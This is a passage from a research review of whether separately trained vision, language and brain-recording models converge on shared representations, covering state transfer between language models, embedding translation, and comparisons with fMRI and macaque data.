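These results are consistent with the collapse of neighbour overlap in galleries of millions. The within-class score uses all distances among a few dozen images, and models can agree on most of that ordering without having the same nearest neighbour among thousands of close candidates. The percentages also depend on the ceiling, which is how much vision models agree with each other. If that agreement is lower within classes, the same vision-language score becomes a higher percentage.

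### Several captions for one image

Images and captions rarely match one-to-one in real data, since one picture can have many captions and one caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects neighbour overlap using CycleReward, a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real image. They gradually added images while keeping the text fixed, then did the reverse with captions. Overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. It also fell on Wikipedia data with up to five real images per caption or five real captions per image.

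We can learn little about the models from the fall. Suppose a prompt about a dog on a beach has 12 images. The nearest neighbours of any one of them are likely to be the other 11, which can fill all ten places on the vision model's list. The 12 images share one caption, which the procedure excludes from the language model's list because it is the query. The language model's ten neighbours must then come from other prompts, so the overlap approaches zero even if both models represent the scene in the same way.

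RSA and CKA confirm this, since both stayed nearly flat on the same data. CKA ranged from 0.63 to 0.66 as images were added and from 0.47 to 0.50 as captions were added. Koepke and colleagues therefore describe the drop as a limitation of the neighbour test. Their abstract still lists lower alignment on such data as evidence against convergence, but these results don't support that interpretation.

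### When each side has information of its own

In natural data, nobody knows exactly how much information an image and its caption share. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, controlled the amount by building artificial data. Each example had two inputs that shared some features, while other features were private to one input. The label depended on a fixed number of features, and they varied how many of these were private. They then trained a separate network on each input to predict the label, and compared the two networks with CKA.

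When the label depended only on shared features, deeper networks became more aligned, even if one input was a heavily transformed version of the other. As more of the relevant features became private, the maximum alignment across pairs of networks fell, and extra depth stopped raising alignment. Deeper networks still predicted the labels better, so performance can keep improving without convergence, as the information cap implies.

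Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also repeated the 2024 comparison after deleting random characters from the Wikipedia captions and replacing random pixels in the images with noise. Alignment fell, and at 25% corruption it no longer rose with language-model performance. This is weaker evidence, because garbled text is unlike the models' usual input and they may have failed to process it.

In small networks trained on real datasets, the correlation between alignment and performance depended on the task. For recognising digits from images and recordings of spoken digits, which carry the same information, it was 0.94 for the image network and 0.97 for the audio network. For recognising emotions from video, sound and text, all the correlations were negative, between −0.15 and −0.37. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports that training networks to align can reduce performance when most of the useful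 information is in one modality. In sarcasm detection, much of the information emerges only when modalities are combined, for example when a cheerful sentence comes with a bored expression, so separate models of each modality can't converge on it.

These results are also relevant to general-purpose models, which benefit from information that only their own modality provides. A better vision model may represent more of what captions mention, which would raise its alignment with language models. It may also represent more of what captions omit, which could lower that alignment.

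So far, the first effect seems to dominate among video models. Zhu and colleagues found that, among models trained without text, those better at recognising actions aligned better with Gemma 2. So did those better at estimating depth and camera position, which captions rarely mention. Alignment was only weakly related to how well models tracked individual points through a video, which depends on very local detail.

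### Concepts learned from text alone

Words for sensations and movements are another test of what text leaves out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, and compared their ratings with existing human ones. Seven scales covered general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how strongly people experience the thing by smell. Five covered movement, such as how much the thing involves the hands or the legs.

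The benchmark was how well one person's ratings match another's. A model met it if its match with individual people was not detectably worse.

| Scales | Comparisons (four models) | Benchmark met |
|---|---|---|
| General properties | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had learned from images as well as text, and its advantage was greatest on scales that people's ratings link closely to vision. The strength of that link explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM, which learned only from text. This suggests that images supply something that text lacks, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. All four models are now several generations old.

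The ratings are also answers to questions, so a model could encode more about smell or movement in its internal representations than its answers show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which additional training on some of the human ratings substantially improved language models' ratings. The extra training may have brought out knowledge the models already had, or taught them something about the senses that they hadn't learned from ordinary text.

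## Putting one language model's internal state into another

Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change its kernel, so two models can arrange the same inputs identically and still not be able to use each other's vectors. A model's later layers depend on particular coordinates and would produce nonsense from rotated input. McCann (2026) found that separately trained transformers that compute the same function differ internally by what looks like a random rotation. After undoing the rotation, McCann could move steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour) between models without retraining.

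If two models' centred kernels of inner products are identical, some rotation or reflection maps one model's centred vectors exactly onto the other's. Real kernels match only partly, and we can't tell from their similarity score whether one model could use the other's states. To find out, we have to convert a state from one model, insert it into the other and see what the receiving model does.

### Replacing Germany with France

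*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on factual recall. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the recipient model normally answers "Berlin". The researchers take another model's hidden state at the word "France" (the vector it computes for that token at one layer), convert it, and write it over the recipient's hidden state at "Germany". The transfer succeeds if the recipient now answers "Paris".

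Earlier research suggests that factual recall resembles a lookup, in which early and middle layers build a key at the subject's last token and later layers use it to retrieve the answer. The experiment therefore swaps only the internal state at the subject word, so that the recipient model's own later layers must retrieve the answer.

The conversion consists of a rotation and a single change of scale, both calculated directly from matched examples:

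1. Collect both models' states for the same training facts, fewer than 5,000 in total.
2. Subtract each model's average state, $\mu_A$ for the donor and $\mu_B$ for the recipient. Put the results in two tables, $\tilde Z_A$ and $\tilde Z_B$, with one column per fact.
3. Multiply the tables to get $\tilde Z_B\tilde Z_A^{\top}$, which records how each entry of the recipient's states varies with each entry of the donor's.
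4. Factor this product by singular value decomposition into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths. Drop the strengths and keep $R=UV^{\top}$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes solution, the rotation that brings the donor's centred states closest to the recipient's.
5. Set the scale $s$ to the overall size of the recipient's table divided by that of the donor's.

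A new donor state $z_A$ then becomes

$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+sR\,(z_A-\mu_A),\qquad s=\frac{\lVert\tilde Z_B\rVert_F}{\lVert\tilde Z_A\rVert_F}$$

Suppose, for example, that each state has two entries. After centring, the donor has France at (1, 0), Germany at (0, 1) and Japan at (−1, −1), and the recipient has them at (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (2, −2). The procedure finds a quarter turn anticlockwise and a scale factor of 2. If Italy, which was not in the training data, is at (1, 1) in the donor, the map predicts (−2, 2) for the recipient. The prediction is right only if Italy has the same position relative to the other countries in the recipient as in the donor.

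A rotation with one scale factor preserves every angle and all relative distances, so it can't create a resemblance that the two models lack. (Here "rotation" includes reflections, and maps between vectors of different lengths.)

### How often the answer changes

Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs of language models, drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair kept only those that both models could recall. The subjects of the test facts did not appear in the training data. The researchers used a separate validation set to choose which layers to swap.

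| State inserted into the recipient | Swaps that produced the new subject's answer |
|---|---|
| Recipient's own state for the new subject | Median 55% (44–65%) |
| Rotated donor state | Median 41% (34–46%) |
| Best control for each pair, such as a random rotation | 0.6–2.2% |

The 55% is a better benchmark than 100% because even the recipient's own "France" state often fails. It probably fails because information about Germany has already spread to other parts of the network. In individual pairs, the donor's state worked 60% to 93% as often as the recipient's own.

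Transfers did not consistently work better between models from the same family. The highest transfer accuracy, 46%, came from inserting states from GLM-4-9B into Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different companies. Transfers between Qwen models reached only 60–69% of the recipient's own rate.

Larger donors didn't do better either. Of the seven donors tested with Llama-3.1-8B, the largest, with 27 billion parameters, had the lowest accuracy (35%), while one with 3 billion reached 45%. This comparison is rough because each pair of models used different facts. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they grow, but these results show only that they are alike.

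More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can stretch some directions more than others, was significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. A small trained neural network was also better in one pair and worse in 11. Part of the rotation's advantage may come from the length of the converted vectors, since regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average. After Cheng and colleagues rescaled the regression's output, it was better than the rotation in four pairs and worse in three.

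#### Chains and 256 components

Passing a state from model A to model C through an intermediate model B kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of passing it directly. Errors should accumulate over the two steps if each pair of models matches in its own way, so this result suggests that the models share a single arrangement.

Cheng and colleagues also reduced each model's hidden states, which have thousands of entries in models of this size, to their 256 strongest directions of variation. The rotation then kept a median of 74% of its full accuracy. Much of what the models share is therefore fairly low-dimensional, but the weaker directions also contribute.

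The swap also recovered 18% of what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. Control methods recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the recipient failed to recall these facts because it built a poor key for them. But the donor's state may also have supplied part of the answer, because in a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before "France".

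### When a working combination proves little

Model stitching joins the front of one network to the back of another. It can work even when the two networks were trained on unrelated images, which is a reason for caution in interpreting its success. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined a network trained on plain patches of colour to one trained on grey handwritten digits. After they trained the connecting layer, the combined network sorted the colours into the digit network's ten classes with 100% accuracy, although the images contained no digits.

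Smith and colleagues also joined a network trained on ImageNet photographs to one trained to recognise birds by their songs. The hybrid classified ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, better than the 78% the birdsong network achieved on its own task. Accuracy again reached 100% even when they fed clusters of random vectors into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier.

Smith and colleagues think these results occur because the connecting layer only needs well-separated clusters, which it can assign to the receiving network's classes in any order. Accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters. They reject a shared understanding of reality as the explanation. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that such false matches occur because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes each model ignores.

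This objection has less force against Plato's Key. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes layers trained to connect two models for a task from maps fitted directly to match two representations. The rotation in Plato's Key is the second kind. It also has to work for subjects outside its training data, which an arbitrary assignment of clusters could not do.

However, a swap can succeed even if the two models represent different things about France. The converted state only has to identify France well enough for the recipient to retrieve "Paris". In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) similarly distinguishes transferring a "vehicle" (a pattern of activity that affects the output) from transferring its meaning.

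### Beyond matched facts

Cheng and colleagues tested one kind of task, using facts that both models had already learned, and replaced the model's internal state at a single word. Transfer can fail under other conditions, even when the converted states look very similar to the recipient's own.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from the internal states of a language model with 160 million parameters to those of one with 410 million. The converted states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. The larger model answered 8.8% of 396 multi-step questions correctly on its own. When Zhang and Xin replaced its states with converted ones, accuracy fell to 0.3%, or 0.8% after they corrected the vectors' lengths. Reinserting the model's own states left accuracy at 8.8%,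 so the insertion procedure did not cause the drop.

If all of a model's states share a large common component, two states can have a high cosine similarity even when they differ in ways that matter. Plato's Key removes the average before fitting its rotation, whereas Zhang and Xin measured the similarity of whole vectors. They also replaced states throughout the prompt, which is a much harsher intervention than changing one word.

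Cárdenas Piepereit converted states with a small neural network and inserted them into a generic "Answer:" prompt. The generated text moved towards the donor's question in only one of three model pairs. In that pair, it matched the right question in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none for the control. Neither pair with Mistral-7B as recipient showed an effect, although the converted states could be matched to the right question among 20 candidates 45–50% of the time. Since Cheng and colleagues transferred facts into a Mistral-7B model with 34% accuracy, the failure may be due more to the method or the task than to the model.

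The rotation can be fitted on text other than the kind of facts being tested. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used models each trained on a single language, with separate texts. They fitted a rotation on translated sentences, then inserted English states into a German model as it completed factual statements. In most cases the prediction changed to the English model's answer, and the same pattern held for five target languages. The success rate they highlight counts any rise in the probability of the donor's answer, which is an easier standard than making the recipient generate it.

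Zhou and colleagues also provide evidence of a trend, which Plato's Key does not provide for its larger models. CKA between models of different languages rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and it stayed well above the score for shuffled translations. But these models are tiny, with at most 125 million parameters, and the trend is in similarity rather than in successful swaps.

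### Translating embeddings without matched examples

All these maps rely on matched inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement to test what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that models with the same objective and modality converge so closely that one can learn to translate between their representations without knowing which vectors correspond. This is stronger than the original hypothesis because it requires a translation, but narrower because it doesn't cover models with different objectives or modalities.

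The vec2vec method translates between text embeddings, the single vectors that specialised models produce for whole passages so that a search system can find similar ones. It trains small networks to convert each model's embeddings into a common space and then into the other model's space. One part of the training makes the converted embeddings statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Another makes an embedding return to its starting point when it is converted to the other model's space and back, and a third preserves the similarities between pairs of embeddings. Removing any one of these parts reduced the share of correct matches to zero.

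Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages from each of two models, with no passage in both sets. They then converted new embeddings and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Some models were similar enough that their embeddings matched without any translation. For the others, the results were:

| Test | Correct nearest match |
|---|---|
| New passages from the same Wikipedia-based dataset | 82–100% |
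| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Passages from the first dataset, to or from CLIP's text embeddings | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence that text embedding models share detailed geometry, since chance would give about 0.01%. For certain model pairs, a tool for reconstructing text from embeddings could also use the converted embeddings to extract some information from up to 80% of a set of company emails, without access to the model that produced the original embeddings.

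The shared geometry is less universal than the paper's title suggests. The translation often failed on medical records. Between CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, and two of the five text models, it found the correct match at most 1% of the time in either direction. The method also needs a lot of data. With only 10,000 embeddings from one model, it found the correct match 1% of the time, compared with 81% for 50,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

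Embedding models all learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, which may make them more alike than ordinary language models. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that matched examples still help align hidden states. Wasserstein Procrustes, a method designed for aligning data without known matches, did significantly worse than their rotation in 16 of 20 pairs.

### Has the hypothesis been validated?

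Two days after Plato's Key appeared, AI researcher Andrew Trask argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026) that neural networks are converging on "the same neurons" and that companies are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. If so, he wrote, developers could train new models much more cheaply by transplanting neurons from old ones. He also expects AI capabilities to level off once models run out of new concepts to learn.

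The experiment supports part of this. Inserting one model's state into another changed the second model's answer, which is stronger evidence than a similarity score, and it worked across models from different developers. But the transfer used a rotation, which mixes every entry of a vector with many others. If the two networks had the same neurons in a different order, reordering the entries would be enough to transfer a state. Cheng and colleagues also transferred temporary states, not the weights that a network learns in training, so their result doesn't show that developers could transplant neurons.

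Trask also suggests that 99.99% of what a new model learns duplicates what earlier models learned. Plato's Key doesn't measure this, and its main test leaves out facts that only one of the two models knows. The paper therefore can't show how much of the two models' knowledge overlaps or whether future models will run out of things to learn.

His claim extends to networks trained on images, but all 12 models in the experiment were language models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) reports a rotation that connects separately trained image and text encoders. Most comparisons of existing vision and language models, however, have found mainly coarse agreement. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same human writing, which could explain why they agree about France.

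## Dimensions that networks share with each other and with brains

Two language models may agree because they learned from the same websites. Brains are a more independent comparison because they are products of evolution and personal experience, not of training on internet data. If networks and brains still represent things in similar ways, a shared training set can't be the reason.

Huh and colleagues cited earlier findings of similarity between networks and brains as support for their hypothesis, but conceded that it may come from "similarities in the task and data constraints" that both face. This could mean that both have to model the same world, or, more narrowly, that people train networks to do human tasks using photographs taken by humans.

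### Comparing a network with a brain

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Participants look at pictures in the scanner, and researchers give the same pictures to a network. RSA can then compare the distances between the brain's responses to the pictures with the distances between the network's responses.

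An encoding model is the more common method. It predicts each voxel's response from the network's features. Put the network's vectors in a table $X$, with one row per picture, and the voxel responses in a table $Y$. Ridge regression finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights to reduce fitting to noise. Researchers then predict the responses to pictures they left out of the fitting. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses.

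Testing on new pictures guards against fitting noise, but the regression can still reweight the network's features freely. Suppose a network's vectors have two entries, one for background colour on a scale from −100 to 100, and one that is 1 if the picture contains an animal and 0 if not. A voxel that responds only to animals would get a near-perfect encoding score, because the regression can give colour a weight of zero. The RSA score would be close to zero, because colour determines almost every distance in the network.

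Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, warn that this flexibility can hide important differences, and note that networks with very different designs often predict brain responses about equally well. Larger models also have an advantage because their longer vectors give the regression more features. RSA avoids fitted weights, but a network scores badly if it has the right features in the wrong proportions.

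### Scoring dimensions one at a time

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) scored more than 200,000 network dimensions separately, because a single score for a whole network doesn't show which of its features the brain shares. They found the dimensions by applying principal component analysis to each layer's responses to pictures, so each dimension is a direction along which those responses vary.

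Each dimension $d$ received two scores, based on 872 photographs that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen in the scanner:

$$\text{universality}(d)=\operatorname*{median}_{m}\; r_{d,m},\qquad \text{brain similarity}(d)=\operatorname*{mean}_{s}\; r_{d,s}$$

Here $r_{d,m}$ is how accurately ridge regression predicts dimension $d$ from another network $m$, and $r_{d,s}$ is how accurately the dimension can be predicted from the fMRI responses of person $s$. The second prediction reverses the usual encoding model, which predicts brain responses from a network. A dimension's universality is near 1 if most other networks contain the information needed to reconstruct it.

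Chen and Bonner did this for four sets of networks. The last two columns give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for how much of a layer's variation each dimension captures.

| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
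| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the brain data. A small group scored high on both. Very few were similar to the brain but rare among networks. If brain-like features required a particular architecture or task, one would expect many dimensions of this kind.

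The correlation is highest for the untrained networks, so it can't by itself show that networks learn what brains learn. Even random filters produce some common dimensions from photographs, such as broad gradients of light and dark. But the most universal dimensions of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than those of untrained ones. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures into people, animals, food and sports. Their RSA score with descriptions of the pictures was 0.37, compared with 0.05 for untrained networks and 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

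Universality and brain similarity varied in much the same way when Chen and Bonner matched dimensions one to one, without reweighting, so flexible fitting doesn't explain these results either.

They then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared it with visual cortex using RSA, and the scores for trained networks rose slightly. RSA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variation and is barely affected by agreement on the rest, so networks and brains may share more than these few dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that visual cortex spreads information about scenes over thousands of dimensions that different people share.

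Within each set, the trained networks had learned from what Chen and Bonner call a "shared visual diet". In a preliminary check, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on separate collections of images of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared dimensions were again the most similar to the brain.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 vision models

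Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a team that includes Bonner, asked what the shared dimensions contain. They used a larger collection of models and a stricter way of matching:

1. Give each of 162 models 22,248 photographs from the THINGS database, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and take the vectors from the second-to-last layer.
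2. Build each model's table of similarities $S$, using a kernel in which similarity falls off with distance.
3. Approximate the table as $S\approx WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of some property in each photograph.
4. For every pair of models, match the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other so that total agreement is as high as possible.

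A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its 161 partners:

$$\text{universality}(k)=\frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'}\cos^2\!\big(w_k,\,w'_{\pi(k)}\big)$$

Here $w_k$ is the dimension's column and $w'_{\pi(k)}$ is its partner in model $m'$. Mahner and colleagues also corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the photographs. Their comparison requires a single dimension to match another single dimension, whereas Chen and Bonner's main analysis allowed a mixture of many features to reproduce one dimension.

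The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on the same model gives a median agreement of only 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of a realistic maximum.

Online participants then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the photographs shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions. Only 4% of the most universal dimensions had no theme, and 80% involved a concept such as animals or food. The most universal dimensions mostly separated one kind of object from another, while the least universal mostly varied among photographs of the same kind of object. Vision models therefore agree most with each other on what kind of thing a picture shows, and this is also what they agree on most with language models.

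Removing an unshared dimension worsened the approximation of a model's own similarity table about as much as removing a universal one, and the correlation between a dimension's universality and its importance was 0.01. A handful of universal dimensions may therefore account for a model's RSA score with the brain while much of the model's own geometry remains specific to it.

#### What makes a model's dimensions universal

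Mahner and colleagues averaged the 50 scores of each model and looked for properties that predict the average.

| Property | Models compared | Relation to universality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | $r=0.08$, not significant |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | $\rho=-0.04$, not significant |
| Architecture | 64 | Not significant |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | Not significant |
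| Choice of web images for CLIP | 7 | Scores varied less than among random models |
| One of many narrow visual tasks | 23 | Strong effect |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence for this is good for size and accuracy, which matters for whether scale causes convergence, but weaker for the training objective. The 23 models in the last row had the same architecture and training images, but those that learned to recognise objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometry or on tasks such as removing noise. Among ten self-supervised models, those with contrastive training had more universal dimensions than the rest, by 1.76 standard deviations. With so few models, this large difference narrowly missed significance after correction ($p=0.065$).

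Training images can matter too, at least in extreme cases. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. All these tests compare whole models, so they don't explain why some dimensions recur and others don't.

#### Macaques and the odd one out

Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting electrical recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex ($r=0.74$), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They were also better at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out ($r=0.76$). Mahner and colleagues then split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of people's choices and the other half 37%, a small but reliable difference, with 33% expected by chance.

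The macaque result is important because monkeys don't learn the names of objects, so human language can't have shaped their visual cortex. The result doesn't rule out every human influence, because macaques have a visual system much like ours and the experimenters showed them photographs chosen to cover things that people have words for.

Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models given extra training to match human similarity judgments, and universality rose in eight of them. They take this as a sign that universal dimensions capture structure that biological vision also captures. But if making a model more human-like brings it closer to other models, the structure that models share may partly reflect how humans judge similarity.

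### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Existing models differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affect their similarity to brains. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, varying the model size, the amount of training and the type of image. They compared the models with fMRI data and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity and tracks its timing much more precisely than fMRI.

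Before training, DINOv3 had an average encoding score of 0.03. Training raised the average to 0.09, and the best voxel reached about 0.45. A regression on the untrained network's random features therefore achieved a third of the final average. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of training.

Larger models scored consistently but only slightly higher. The score rose 11%, from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, about fifty times as many. Larger versions also have longer vectors, which could account for some of the gain. The gain was greatest in frontal regions and smaller in early visual cortex.

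Raugel and colleagues tested how the kind of training image affects a network's similarity to the brain. They trained three networks of the same design on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, another on satellite images and the third on microscope images of cells. Similarity to the brain rose during training in all three, even though human vision did not develop from microscope images. Some of the agreement must therefore come from regularities that very different images share. But the network trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest similarity scores, in both early visual cortex and frontal regions.

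Raugel and colleagues suggest that training on photographs helps because photographs resemble what brains are exposed to. But the test pictures were also ordinary photographs, so a network trained on photographs may have had better features for describing them. Showing people satellite and cell images in the scanner would help separate these explanations.

The networks also came to resemble early visual regions of the brain first and frontal regions last. The time a region took to reach half its final score correlated with its distance from primary visual cortex ($r=0.91$). Regions that took longer also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood ($r=0.88$). This order could reflect a parallel with human development, or only that simple features are easier for any system to learn. The study covers a single family of models, so other training methods might produce a different order.

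### Where people's brains agree with each other

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't require fitting weights. They divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 180 regions and measured the distances between each region's responses to different stimuli. They compared these distances between people, and then with the distances in 37 vision and language models.

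Brain regions that responded more similarly across people also matched vision models more closely, and a simple curve accounted for 94% of the variation between regions. This would be expected if vision models capture the part of visual processing that people share. But noisy recordings lower both scores, so part of the relationship reflects where fMRI works well. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla acknowledge this, and point out that differences in signal quality can't explain why separate regions respond to different content.

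The language models received captions instead of pictures. They mainly matched the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region towards the side and back of the brain that responds to bodies and movement, and they scored higher there than the vision models. Their scores were near zero or negative in early visual cortex and in regions that represent the layout of a scene.

Much of the agreement in the lateral region depends on whether a picture contains a person or an animal. For each group of regions, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla extracted the main dimension that people's responses share. In the lateral region, this dimension separates pictures with people or animals from all others, and removing it lowered the agreement between people by 30%. Removing the main dimensions of early visual cortex and the scene regions lowered the agreement there by only 8% and 4%, respectively. With the THINGS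 dataset, which mostly shows single objects, the lateral region no longer stood out. Brains and language models therefore do match, but only coarsely, and the match can disappear with a different choice of pictures.

### Do larger language models predict the brain better?

If brains and language models approach the same representation, better language models should be more brain-like. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that the evidence generally supports this. In one of them, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that models' predictions of brain activity improve with the logarithm of model size. Models trained on several modalities also tended to do better than language models, though in one study their advantage did not extend to visual areas.

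However, 22 of the 25 studies used encoding models, so vector length is a serious concern. López-Cardona and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length. Once they accounted for what the untrained models could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were almost as brain-like as models trained on billions. So similarity to the brain may stop rising long before language ability does.

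López-Cardona and colleagues still consider the evidence on scale favourable. They judged each study qualitatively and did not combine effect sizes, so their review shows the direction of most studies' results but not the size of the effect after correcting for vector length.

#### Networks trained on brain recordings

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The test data came from six people watching three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*.

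Successive moments of a brain recording resemble each other, as do those of a television programme, so two models can share neighbours just because both signals change slowly. Waehner and colleagues therefore estimated the chance level by shifting one whole signal in time relative to the other, which breaks the link between the recording and the programme but keeps both signals smooth. Shuffling the moments would have removed that smoothness and set the chance level too low. For one family of EEG models, neighbour overlap with DINOv2 rose with model size, but the chance level rose about as much.

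EEG models became more similar to models from other families as their vectors got better at predicting standard EEG measures, such as the strength of different brain rhythms. Some of this result is expected, because two models that both track brain rhythms well will be alike in that respect. Model size did not consistently predict similarity.

The EEG models' agreement with vision and language models was modest. As EEG models improved, their CKA with language models rose, but neighbour overlap showed no consistent trend. This is the reverse of the Aristotelian pattern, in which neighbour overlap rises and CKA does not. The study used only six participants and one television series, so the result may not generalise.

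### Shared photographs and shared tasks

Bosch and colleagues argue that these shared dimensions don't require a universal model of reality. Under their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals and resources, and two systems have similar representations to the extent that these overlap. Vision networks learn from photographs that people took, are often trained to name categories that people invented, and in many cases have designs inspired by the visual system. They may therefore resemble brains because both belong to one human-centred cluster of systems.

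On this view, differences between systems are often useful adaptations. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and Bosch and colleagues expect that even a bee with a larger brain and more experience would not develop human representations. They also point to systematic differences between people and networks, such as that many vision networks recognise objects by texture where people rely on shape.

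The bee example is weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than it seems, because Huh and colleagues expect full convergence only when observations carry the same information. The two accounts differ more clearly about learners that receive the same information but have different goals. The evidence on such learners is mixed. Chen and Bonner found a common core among networks trained on different tasks, while Mahner and colleagues found that the task strongly affected how universal a network's dimensions were.

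The Umwelt hypothesis is also hard to refute. It allows for some universal representations and attributes them to demands that different systems share, so almost any agreement fits once someone identifies a shared demand. To test it, researchers would have to specify the relevant demands in advance and predict which systems will agree. Bosch and colleagues propose sampling much more widely, including other species, unfamiliar architectures, and senses such as smell and echolocation.

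## Whether the agreement comes from the world or from shared human data

Separately trained models may agree because most large language models learn from the same public internet, most recent networks are transformers, and the people who build them copy each other's methods. If so, the agreement reflects what people write and photograph and how they build models, which makes it weak evidence about the world. The resemblance between networks and brains doesn't rule this out, because people chose the pictures used to compare them.

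Huh and colleagues concede part of this, noting that AI researchers often want systems that reason and perform like people, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", the idea that a design can succeed because it suits the available computer chips. Models could then resemble each other because nobody has developed the alternatives at scale.

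"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also limits where it predicts convergence. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, and robots are expensive and slow, which restricts the amount and variety of training data. Special-purpose systems may not converge either. A network that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and a narrow task can reward shortcuts that are "detached from reality". These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, since one can blame almost any failure to converge on too little data or too narrow a task.

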